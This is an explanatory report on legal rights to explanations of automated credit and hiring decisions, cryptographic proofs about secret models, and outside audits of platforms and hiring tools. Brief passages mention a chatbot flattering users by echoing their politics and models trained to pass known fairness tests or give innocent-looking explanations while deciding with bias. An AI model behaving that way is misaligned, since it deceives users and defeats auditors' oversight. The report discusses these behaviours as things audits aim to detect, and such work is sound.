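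Hubrig objects that the German judgments turn a right to understand how companies assess people into a way to limit damage afterwards. Someone who wants to know how SCHUFA weighs her data before she looks for a flat can claim an explanation only after she has lost a flat to another applicant. This is a serious drawback for recourse, since an explanation is most useful before the application that matters. It matters less for contestation, which requires an existing decision.

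In spring 2026, SCHUFA began replacing the disputed scores with a new one that has twelve published criteria, though Hubrig doubts that these are as transparent as they seem. The new score could help ordinary customers more than any of the judgments, because a simpler model needs less explaining and customers don't have to be refused before they benefit. According to Blasek, SCHUFA says its move towards transparency started in 2022, before the European ruling.

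A new provision on scoring in Germany's data protection act took effect on 20 November 2026. An earlier draft, which lapsed with the previous parliament, would have required agencies to disclose the weights of categories and of the individual criteria that affected a score most. That is arguably a better compromise than disclosing only the types of data, because it gives customers an overview and adds detail only on the criteria that mattered most.

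### The fine against Uber

Regulators can also act without waiting for a customer to sue. The Dutch data protection authority's fine of €824,990,000 against Uber became public in October 2026. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the software closed the accounts permanently, so the drivers could no longer earn money through Uber. The investigation began with complaints from 171 drivers in France about incidents between 2018 and 2022.

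The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The second finding is based on Article 13 of the GDPR, which covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data. Uber should therefore have given drivers meaningful information about the logic in a general notice before any software suspended them, and not only on request afterwards. Such a notice can't explain an individual suspension, but Uber could have used it to warn drivers that they might lose their accounts because of low ratings.

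The fine also covers the unlawful decisions, so its size is a poor guide to the penalty for an inadequate explanation alone. The published finding doesn't specify which details were missing, so other companies can't use it as a standard. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed.

### What newer European laws add

Under the GDPR, a loan applicant may have no right to an explanation if a bank employee makes the final decision and the score is only one consideration among several. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act should help fill this large gap, because it covers decisions that certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, merely support. The company using the system has to give the person affected a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Explaining the system's role could be especially useful where a model is only one part of a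 longer process, because the applicant would find out whether the score or something else led to the refusal.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). A right that covers only high-risk systems will probably be of little practical use until those duties take effect.

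The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive is more specific to loans and lets a consumer ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether she can repay. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her view and a review of the decision. The combination is valuable to a refused applicant because a person at the lender would have to discuss the explanation with her. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 20 November 2025 and apply it a year later. Germany was late, and a parliamentary committee was still reporting on the bill in April 2026 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026).

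None of these laws specifies an explanation method or how many factors an explanation must include. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, a review of cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU, argues that the AI Act leaves open many of the same questions as the GDPR, including who has the right to an explanation, what it must contain and how to balance it against other interests. It recommends using existing GDPR cases as a guide. Under that approach, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would also shape explanations under Article 86, and a long technical report would be as inadequate there as a formula was for CK.

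### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to quantify the Act's requirements. They chose ten widely used explanation methods and rated each from 1 to 5 on several properties. ChatGPT proposed the initial ratings, and the researchers revised each one after consulting the literature. The team's legal expert determined which properties each article of the Act requires.

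In their reading, an explanation under Article 86 has to be faithful, which means that it includes the features that influenced the result and no others. It must be robust, so that similar cases get similar explanations and, less strictly, nobody can easily manipulate them. It must also be short. It does not have to cover the model's full reasoning or go into fine detail. The total is the average of the three requirements:

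$$S=\frac{1}{3}\left(\text{faithfulness}+\text{robustness}+\text{brevity}\right)$$

Each part is a rating, or an average of ratings, divided by 5. Within robustness, resistance to manipulation counts half as much as stability. SHAP received 5 for both aspects of faithfulness, 4 for both aspects of robustness and 3 for brevity, so its total is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.80. The researchers' formula and ratings give these results for six of the methods:

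| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Total for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchor rules | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (if-then rules guided by SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| ICE curves | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP's lead depends heavily on its rating of 4 for stability, while anchors and counterfactuals got 1. That rating seems too high for the estimated SHAP values that companies normally use, since Hwang and colleagues found that the top feature could change between runs for the same person. If SHAP's stability were also rated 1, its total would fall to 0.67, just below that of anchors. Sovrano and colleagues found that moderate changes to the legal weights did not change the ranking, but they did not vary the methods'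 ratings, which are more doubtful than the weights.

They present the totals as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance. Even as a guide, the ranking is hard to reconcile with what judges have said. SHAP ranks first, but it can't tell a customer how a variation in her data would have changed the result, the only form of explanation the Court of Justice specifically suggested. The framework also doesn't rate whether a lay person can understand an explanation, or whether she can use it to contest a decision, which State and colleagues' legal experts considered crucial.

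## Cryptographic proofs about a model that stays secret

When a bank explains a refusal, the applicant has to trust that the explanation describes the model it used. Publishing the whole model wouldn't remove this doubt. In the law article *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016; final version 2017) point out that people can read a rule and still wonder whether anyone applied it to them. For example, someone facing a tax audit may suspect that an official picked them on a whim.

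An applicant judged by a secret model lacks assurance that the decider used an announced set of rules and applied it consistently in every case. Kroll and colleagues call this property procedural regularity and argue that cryptography can demonstrate it while the rules stay secret. Few applicants could learn anything from a network's weights, so this assurance may be more useful to them than disclosure.

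### From sealed model to checked decision

The method begins with a commitment, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a document in a sealed envelope. The bank runs a public function on its model and a secret random number to get a short string of characters. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the bank can't find a different model that produces the same string.

A commitment alone isn't enough, because the bank could seal nonsense in the envelope or refuse to open it. It therefore adds a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing beyond its truth. For the applicant who scored 0.61, the process could go like this:

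1. Before it accepts applications, the bank publishes a commitment to its network and the threshold of 0.65.
2. She applies. The bank makes a second commitment, to the twenty facts about her, and gives her the key that opens it.
3. The bank runs the network and commits to the result, a refusal.
4. It computes a proof that the model in the first commitment, applied to the facts in the second, gives the result in the third.
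5. A program on her phone, or on a debt adviser's computer, checks the proof.

The program can't verify that her income is right, so she has to check the twenty facts herself. Anyone can compare the commitments that different customers received, which would differ if the bank had used one model for her and another for her neighbour. A regulator could examine the model before the bank commits to it, and a court could later order the bank to reveal the committed model.

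A tax office needs to publish its first commitment before the returns arrive. Otherwise, a corrupt office could look at one person's return, write a rule to catch it, and then apply that rule consistently to everyone.

### How a proof can convince without revealing

The bank's network multiplies a value by a weight 5,440 times for each applicant. To prove that the network did this correctly, the bank's software turns the calculation into equations between whole numbers. Checking every equation openly would reveal the weights, so proof systems use random tests instead. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, one of the most common of these tests.

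Suppose the bank has committed to two hidden numbers, 5 and 6, and states that they add up to 11. It sends the formula 5 + x, which gives the first number when x is 0 and the second when x is 1. The checking program confirms that these add up to 11. It then picks a random x, say 7, and asks the bank to use the commitment to show what the value should be at 7. The answer is 12, which matches 5 + 7.

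If the bank had falsely stated a total of 12, it would have needed a different formula, such as 5 + 2x, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 12. But that formula gives 19 when x is 7. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula almost never matches the true one at a random x from a huge range. With more numbers, each round halves the number of terms left, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

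This toy version reveals the 5 and the 6. Zero-knowledge systems prevent this by masking the formulas with more random numbers. A public function can also supply the random x, so the bank can send the whole proof as one file.

### Proving that a hidden model is fair

Kroll and colleagues noted that the same tools could prove that a credit score would not have changed if the applicant's gender were reversed. This would help the woman whose bank told her about her income but left out her sex. The bank would run its committed model twice and prove that both runs gave the same answer, without revealing anything else about the model.

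Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, go further and give each customer a certificate that covers people similar to her. The certificate is a number ε such that

$$\lVert x_{\text{rest}}-x^*_{\text{rest}}\rVert\le\varepsilon\;\Longrightarrow\;f(x)=f(x^*)$$

Here x* is her data, x is anyone else's, and "rest" means all the features except sensitive ones such as sex. Everyone whose other data lie within a distance ε of hers gets the same decision, whatever their sex. To find ε, a program sets the sensitive features to each possible value in turn and measures how far the other features can move before the decision changes. It reports a safe underestimate of the shortest distance, because proving the exact figure would take too much computation.

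A higher ε is better, but the bank's applicant could mistake a low one for a sign of discrimination. She is close to the threshold, so a small change in her income might get her approved. Her ε would then be small even if the network ignored sex completely.

Still, a proof about every case within some distance is useful. A bank could in principle use a similar proof to back the promise that any raise between €280 and €500 would get the applicant her loan. She couldn't otherwise check that promise.

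Other systems prove fairness between groups. Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, require that

$$\bigl|\Pr(\text{approved}\mid\text{group }a)-\Pr(\text{approved}\mid\text{group }b)\bigr|\le\theta$$

If a bank approves 60% of men and 57% of women, it passes when θ is 0.05. The customer sends an auditor a fingerprint of her data and the bank's answer, which adds very little to her wait. She doesn't receive a zero-knowledge proof herself. The bank later proves to the auditor that the approval rates over all these customers were close enough and, using a random check, that nearly all the answers came from the committed model.

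Because of that "nearly", OATH gives an individual less assurance than the five-step process. It should catch a bank that often switches models, but could miss a single switch in her case. Franzese and colleagues also assume that customers give true data and that the bank, its customers and the auditor don't conspire. They make the approval rates match by giving each group its own threshold, which a lender might not be allowed to do for men and women.

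Zhang and Dong (2025), in *FairZK*, save time by deriving limits on how unfair a network can be, so the bank doesn't have to prove the result for each person separately. They proved the fairness of a network with 47 million weights in 343 seconds.

A fairness certificate can also depend on which data the auditor used. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a company that knows the test data in advance can train a model to pass the test and then behave quite differently on new cases. They also found that six of nine published systems were at least partly vulnerable.

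### Questions about the training data

Some complaints concern how the bank made its model. An auditor might want to know how many borrowers from the applicant's region were in the training data, or whether the bank used data it had promised to delete. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents ZkAudit, a system for answering such questions. The company first commits to its training data and final weights, and proves that it produced those weights by training honestly on that data. An auditor can then submit any function of the data and weights, and the company returns the result with a proof that it is correct.

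The audience learns the network's architecture (its arrangement of layers and units) but not the weights or the data. ZkAudit can't detect tampering that happened before the company committed to the data. It also needs a proof of the training itself, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes as much harder than proving a single output, because training takes a long time, often involves random choices, and requires far more computation.

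### Proving that the bank computed an explanation correctly

A dishonest bank could produce a harmless-looking explanation by, for example, explaining a different model from the one that made the decision, or running an unstable method repeatedly and sending the customer the version it likes best. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this for LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on variants of the customer's case.

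The bank commits in advance to its model and, if they aren't public, to LIME's settings, such as the width of the neighbourhood. This stops it from choosing a convenient width for each customer. The random variants are generated from the sum of two numbers, one that the bank fixed beforehand and one that the customer's software sends with her data. Neither side can control the sum, so the bank can't keep drawing samples until an inconvenient factor drops off the list.

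The bank then proves that it generated the variants properly, that the committed model gave the stated outputs, and that the formula is very close to the best possible fit. A standard calculation limits how much better any other formula could be, so the bank can prove the last claim by showing that this limit is tiny, without proving every step of the search.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues tested *ExpProof* on credit and income data, with 300 variants per explanation and the top five features in each. These are the results alongside those of the fairness systems:

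| System | What the bank proves | Network tested | Time to prove | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | People similar to her get the same decision, whatever their sex | Two hidden layers of at most 8 units | 1.17 minutes on average (German credit data) | 43.5 KB |
| OATH | Approval rates for two groups are close | 42.5 million weights | 9.7 seconds per decision, averaged over the audit | – |
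| FairZK | The network's unfairness stays within a limit | 47 million weights | 343 seconds | – |
| ExpProof | The bank ran LIME correctly | Two layers of 16 units | At most about 1.5 minutes | At most about 13 KB |

Checking an *ExpProof* proof, which is the customer's part of the work, took at most about 0.12 seconds. But the networks had only around 600 weights, about a ninth as many as the imaginary bank's. A variant that first looks for the nearest case with a different decision, which tends to make its explanations more meaningful, took 4.85 minutes.

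A proof like this can't improve LIME. If the models f and g produce the same explanation, attaching a proof doesn't change that. The proof also doesn't stop the bank from training a model to make biased decisions and produce innocent-looking explanations, as Yadav, Laufer and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a proof of training could prevent this, but didn't build one.

### Large neural networks in 2026

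Proving a single decision by the bank's small network should be quick, given that *ExpProof* covers 300 outputs and a fitting procedure in about a minute and a half. Language models are a harder case because they have billions of weights. Xia and colleagues collected the speeds that developers reported, measured per token:

| System | Model size | Hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
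| DeepProve | 270 million weights | Ordinary server processors | 0.69 to 0.94 seconds |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One graphics processor | 0.39 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion weights | One graphics processor | 0.26 seconds |
| Attestable | 31 billion weights | One newer graphics processor | 0.019 seconds |

The systems don't all prove the same thing, so the table is only a rough guide. zkLLM proves that a model processed a given text correctly, while Attestable's figure is for generating text. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) concerns audits, in which a company proves how well its committed model performs on text that the auditor chose. Its proving time rose only about eightfold, from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, as the models became about a hundred times larger.

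Hardware and settings can matter just as much. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a model with seven billion weights. Xia and colleagues ran a reworked version of zkLLM on a model of that size and estimated about 25 minutes for a text of 2,048 tokens. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds for 16 tokens with the 2019 model GPT-2 Large, on server processors without a graphics card.

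A loan application might well fit into 2,048 tokens, and the decision needs only one more token. Even 25 minutes of computing seems acceptable for a €10,000 loan, especially if the bank computes proofs only for people who ask. Such proofs would be far less practical for a platform that screens millions of accounts a day.

Older assessments of these proofs are unreliable because the technology is changing quickly. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) describes them as too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of weights, a size that Attestable's system handles. The paper's design instead relies on trusted hardware, a protected part of a chip that certifies which program it ran. This is much faster, but applicants and appeal boards must trust the chip's manufacturer.

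*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a kind of proof that needs less computation. It reveals only selected paths through the network and takes milliseconds. But each proof contains some of the model's weights, so a company that wants to keep all of them secret couldn't use it.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Kroll and colleagues say that rules can be applied consistently and still be bad. A bank could commit to a model that penalises everyone in the applicant's neighbourhood, use it faithfully for years, and prove that every refusal followed from it. The proof would also be valid if the document reader had recorded the applicant's income as €24,000 instead of €42,000. A credit bureau could sign its data digitally, but the signature would only show where a figure came from.

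The bank's commitment also has to cover every step between her data and the decision. If the bank commits only to the network, it can prove her score of 0.61 and still refuse her because of a blacklist left out of the commitment.

Xia and colleagues cite work showing that a company can choose a large model's weights so that the model does no more than a much smaller one, and the proof still passes. Someone who thinks a big, sophisticated model assessed her could therefore be wrong.

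If a bank put a green tick next to each proven statement, customers might easily read too much into it:

| What the program confirms | What the customer can conclude | What she might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The sealed rules give a refusal on these data | Nobody overrode the rules in her case | The refusal was justified |
| Reversing her recorded sex changes nothing | That entry did not decide the result | Nothing in the model stands in for sex |
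| Approval rates for men and women are close | The bank met its target for the two groups | The bank treated her fairly |
| The bank computed the explanation correctly | Nobody altered the figures | The figures tell her what to change |

### What a lay person has to understand and trust

There seem to be no studies of how lay people interpret these proofs, so it is hard to say how common such mistakes would be. People who read ordinary explanations often drew conclusions that the explanations didn't support, and explanations of an adverse court ruling made people less inclined to appeal. A tick labelled "mathematically proven" could well have both effects more strongly. A bank that used one should probably add something like "This confirms that we applied the same rules to you as to everyone else, but not that your data are correct or that the rules are fair."

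The applicant needs to know which statement the bank proved, and about which data. She doesn't need to understand sumcheck, any more than she needs to understand the encryption that protects her online banking. She also doesn't need to know how the model weighs her income, so she needs much less knowledge than she would to predict the model's decisions.

In exchange, she has to trust more people. Unless somebody competent has examined the sealed model, she knows only that the bank applied some unknown rule consistently. She must also be able to find the published commitment and be sure that her neighbour sees the same one. A consumer organisation could check commitments and proofs for thousands of customers at once, since it wouldn't need access to the model.

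Finally, she relies on the people who wrote the checking program. When Xia and colleagues tested their reworked version of zkLLM, it rejected corrupted calculations but still accepted a proof after they changed the model's weights, because the code didn't tie the weights to the statement being proved. They found the flaw because they were looking for such failures, but a customer with the same program would have seen only that the proof passed.

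## Audits of systems and their explanations from outside

A cryptographic proof about a bank's model has to come from the bank, but an outside auditor can often learn something about the system without the bank's help by entering cases and recording the outputs.

In a paired-application test, the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for one fact, such as the applicant's sex. On online platforms, auditors often use test accounts, also called sock puppets, which a program operates according to a script. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) used such accounts to imitate user behaviour. Auditors can also ask real users to donate their data. Donated data show what happens to real people, but the auditor can't control how those people differ. Test accounts give the auditor that control, though they may not behave like any real user. *TikTok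 and the Art of Personalization* (2024) used both test accounts and donated data.

### Testing a bank with invented applicants

Suppose a consumer group invents 800 loan applicants with varied incomes and debts, and randomly labels 400 as men and 400 as women. The bank approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women. By chance, the men may have got slightly better incomes, so the group calculates the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if it repeated the test:

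$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{400}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{400}}=0.035$$

The standard error of the gap is 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap of 10 points, so it runs from about 3 to 17 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the group can't tell from the test whether the gap is small or very large. It would need four times as many applicants to halve the width of the interval.

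Paired applications give a more precise estimate. Suppose the group sends 400 applications twice, once as a man and once as a woman. The bank approves both versions in 190 pairs, only the man in 50, only the woman in 10, and neither in 150. The approval rates are again 60% and 50%, but the standard error falls to about 1.9 points and the interval narrows to roughly 6 to 14 points, because the men and women no longer differ in income or debt.

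The same rates among real customers would be much weaker evidence, since the men might have earned more. But a bank checks identities, so it would probably notice hundreds of fictitious applicants and might report them as fraud. Auditors can test invented customers more easily if the company or a regulator lets them query the model directly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this much access, because the results come from the actual system and don't depend on how it works inside.

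### What Facebook and TikTok told their users

Auditors can test explanations in the same way. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) examined the text that Facebook users saw when they clicked "Why am I seeing this?" next to an ad. The researchers asked 35 colleagues and relatives to install a browser extension, which collected 26,173 ads with their explanations. They then bought ads aimed at these volunteers. Because they had chosen the targeting, they knew what a correct and complete explanation would contain.

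| What the researchers chose | What the explanation gave |
|---|---|
| Two or three attributes (79 campaigns) | Only one of them |
| Two attributes of the same type, one more common than the other (23 campaigns) | The more common one |
| People without a certain attribute (3 campaigns) | Nothing about the excluded attribute |
| An attribute supplied by the data broker Acxiom (3 campaigns) | Acxiom's name, but not the attribute |
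| No location (65 campaigns) | A statement that the advertiser may want to reach people in the user's current location |

Reporting the most common attribute is a poor way to shorten an explanation. When an ad targeted people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the explanation showed video games, which is less informative about why this user saw the ad. This practice may also help advertisers hide their targeting. Someone targeting a sensitive group could add an attribute that nearly everyone has, and the explanation would probably show that one. According to the news site Quartz, Facebook replied that it reviews every ad before publication and aims to catch such attempts then.

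The location statements were arguably not false, because they said only that the advertiser "may" have chosen a location. Andreou and colleagues call them misleading rather than incorrect. The difference hardly matters to a lay reader, who would come away believing something about the advertiser that was untrue in all 65 campaigns.

A sample of 35 acquaintances can't show how often users in general got a misleading explanation, but it is enough to prove that explanations can leave things out, since that takes only one clear example. The explanations also described only the advertiser's choices, although whether a user sees an ad also depends on an auction among advertisers. Andreou and colleagues also examined a separate Facebook page that listed what the company had inferred about each user. Of the reasons this page gave for listing an interest, 97% were vague, such as that the user had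 liked a related page, without naming it.

TikTok gave users reasons for recommending videos, and some were wrong. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, collected these explanations using test accounts. One account had never commented, but the explanations for 34% of its recommended videos included "You commented on similar videos". Other reasons, such as the video being popular in the user's country, appeared in every explanation, so they couldn't show why a user got one video rather than another.

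The error was clear because the test account's activity was scripted. A real user might not have noticed it. Most people can't remember every video they have commented on, and would probably assume that TikTok's records were better than their memory.

These findings may no longer describe either service. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to repeat earlier audits and found them hard to reproduce, with results that often held only for a short time. Facebook's owner, Meta, has also shifted much of its ad targeting from attributes that advertisers pick to AI that finds the audience. An explanation that reports an advertiser's choices therefore covers less of the reason a person sees an ad than it did in 2018, even if it now reports them all correctly.

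Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, used test accounts to study whether users of TikTok's mobile app can change what they see. Each account first watched more than 200 videos on one topic, such as cooking or sports betting, according to Northeastern Global News (2026). The most effective way for an account to reject a topic was to mark videos "Not Interested", an option that Kaplan and colleagues describe as buried in the interface. Once the accounts stopped doing this, the unwanted topic came to dominate many of their feeds again. This is a test of something like recourse. It can reveal that a user who fully understands the button still doesn't get what she asked for, a failure that checking an explanation's wording would miss.

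### New York's compulsory audits of hiring tools

Researchers chose what to audit in all these cases, but New York City made audits compulsory. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent bias audit every year of any automated tool that largely determines whom they hire or promote, and to publish a summary. Employers must also tell candidates that they use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses.

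The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. In the bank example, the women's ratio is 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that American agencies use, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The bank would pass, even though the test with invented applicants had shown that chance was unlikely to explain the gap. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio, but not to reach any particular value.

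Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of these audits on employers', vendors' and auditors' websites. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. But the ratios themselves were often unreliable, mainly because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If an audit covers n known members of a group, of whom the tool selected s, and x other applicants gave no details, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in the range

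$$\frac{s}{n+x}\le\text{selection rate}\le\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose another 100 of the bank's applicants hadn't stated their sex. If all of them were women, the approval rate for women could be anywhere from 200/500 to 300/500, so with the men's rate unchanged, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. The second assumption is probably more realistic, but it still leaves a lot of uncertainty for a document meant to reassure people.

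Some audits had little to do with the employer who published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several companies that use the same tool, even though one company may reject everyone who scores below 80 and another everyone below 50. A few auditors used test data instead of data from real applicants, and at least one set of scores came from a random number generator, so candidates could have learned nothing about the tool from that audit.

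Outsiders also can't easily tell how many employers obey the law. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the largest American companies (the Fortune 500), though over 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The rest may not have broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer gives its output decisive weight, and employers judge that for themselves. Earlier researchers used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

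DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025 and judged its enforcement ineffective. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of these calls never reached the department, so a rejected candidate who suspected a violation would have had trouble reporting it.

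The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, such as asking companies to demonstrate their tools. It has since become more assertive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and has more money and staff and a new research division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's November advice to clients. WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement and tells companies to list the hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published their study. The department is also pursuing hidden fees, subscriptions and personalised prices, so it's unclear how much of the new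 effort will go into hiring.

Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of their AI use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer in New York can satisfy the audit requirement by publishing a bad result, whereas the Illinois ban at least makes such a result unlawful.

### Why outsiders struggle to check explanations

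Andreou and colleagues could check Facebook's explanations because they had set the ad targeting themselves. People outside a bank don't set its decision criteria, but a consumer group could still collect many customers' data, decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many customers such an audit would need.

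They treat a local explanation as a simple rule g together with a region R, the set of people to whom the rule applies. For the anchor "high debt means refusal", R contains everyone with high debt, and g refuses them all. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model f disagree:

$$L=\Pr\bigl(g(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R\bigr)$$

To estimate this, the group needs other customers who fall within the region. If an explanation applies to everyone with high debt, and half of all applicants have high debt, 100 customers provide about 50 checks. But an explanation might apply only to people who resemble the applicant on all twenty facts. If half of all people resemble her on each fact, and the facts are independent, the region contains about one person in a million, and 10,000 customers will probably provide no checks. The bank could then have made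 up the explanation with little risk of being caught.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of customers an audit needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people in the smallest region covered by an explanation. With too few customers, any auditing method gives a wrong answer at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. This result describes the worst case, but they also give an example in which small regions are unavoidable. The data lie on three nested spheres, and the model separates the middle one from the other two. With twenty features, a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most one case in about 1.2 billion.

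The result doesn't apply to SHAP, because a SHAP chart doesn't define a region in which it should hold. Anchors for tables with few features can also be broad enough to check. The theorem assumes that the auditor can't choose which customers to see. If the bank let an auditor invent people who closely resemble the applicant and run the model on them, the auditor could fill the region with test cases instead of waiting for real ones. Some of those people would be unrealistic, but the bank would find it much harder to give a false rule without being caught.

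Even an explanation that passes an audit may mislead, for example by leaving out the applicant's sex. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that someone with more access to the model has to do the auditing. Günther and colleagues attribute such problems to the use of local explanations for arbitrarily complex models, not to faults in particular methods. If they are right, better explanation software won't make the auditor's job much easier.

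### What more access adds

More access also helps with audits of the system itself. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only query a system miss too much. They can't try every possible input, so they mainly find the failures they think to look for. They also can't separately test parts of a system, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs. And, as with fairness certificates, a company that knows the test in advance can prepare for it.

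Casper and colleagues distinguish access to a model's internals from access to information about how the company built and uses it. To illustrate the first, they describe a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot must try many conversations and look for signs of flattery. With access to the internals, she could also check whether the model's activity differs between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can use that activity to tell the two groups apart, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to their politics. An auditor could check in the same way whether the bank's network represents an applicant's sex, though finding that it does wouldn't prove that the network used it.

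The second kind of access includes training data, documentation and the company's own test results. With these, an auditor could check whether the bank had trained its network on past decisions by biased loan officers, which could explain a 10-point gap. Queries can measure such a gap and so show that a bank treats men and women differently, but they often can't show why or how to fix it.

Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of safeguard:

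- software that lets auditors run their own tests on a model without copying it
- secure rooms on the company's premises, similar to the on-site inspections of nuclear facilities
- contracts and laws on confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing

Some AI companies have begun to give named assessors this kind of confidential access. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of the nonprofit METR had received access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

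Both arrangements are voluntary and concern the companies' most advanced models, not decisions about loans or jobs. But a bank could give similar access to its lending model to an assessor, who could compare the explanations in the bank's letters to customers with what the model did. Customers would have to trust the assessor's conclusion, because they couldn't see the evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had, so it would help if the assessor published that too.

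### What an audit can tell a refused applicant

An audit's main result can be easy to understand. Readers need no knowledge of neural networks to follow a result such as "The bank approved 60 of every 100 men and 50 of every 100 women with the same finances," and a newspaper can report it to everyone at once. But the result describes how the bank treats groups, and a refused applicant wants to know about her own case.

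In the test with 400 pairs, the bank refused 200 applications from women. In 50 of those pairs, it approved the identical application from a man. If real applicants were like the invented ones, about one refused woman in four would have got the loan as a man. A refused applicant can't tell from this whether she is one of them. To find out, she would need the bank to rerun her own application with only her sex changed.

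A good audit result doesn't establish whether the bank decided her case correctly either. The bank might approve men and women at the same rate and still have the wrong income on record for her. An audit of explanations has the same limit. If it finds that 95% of the bank's letters are accurate, she still doesn't know whether hers is.

An audit can still help her. She may first suspect discrimination when she reads about the gap, and the published figure gives her a reason to demand a review that her own letter might not have. An audit can also help people who never complain, because a bank that corrects its model afterwards changes its decisions about applicants who didn't know there was a problem. In New York, the notice to candidates may be more immediately useful than the audit, because it tells them before the decision what the tool assesses and that they can ask for an alternative process.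 The law doesn't require the employer to explain a rejection.
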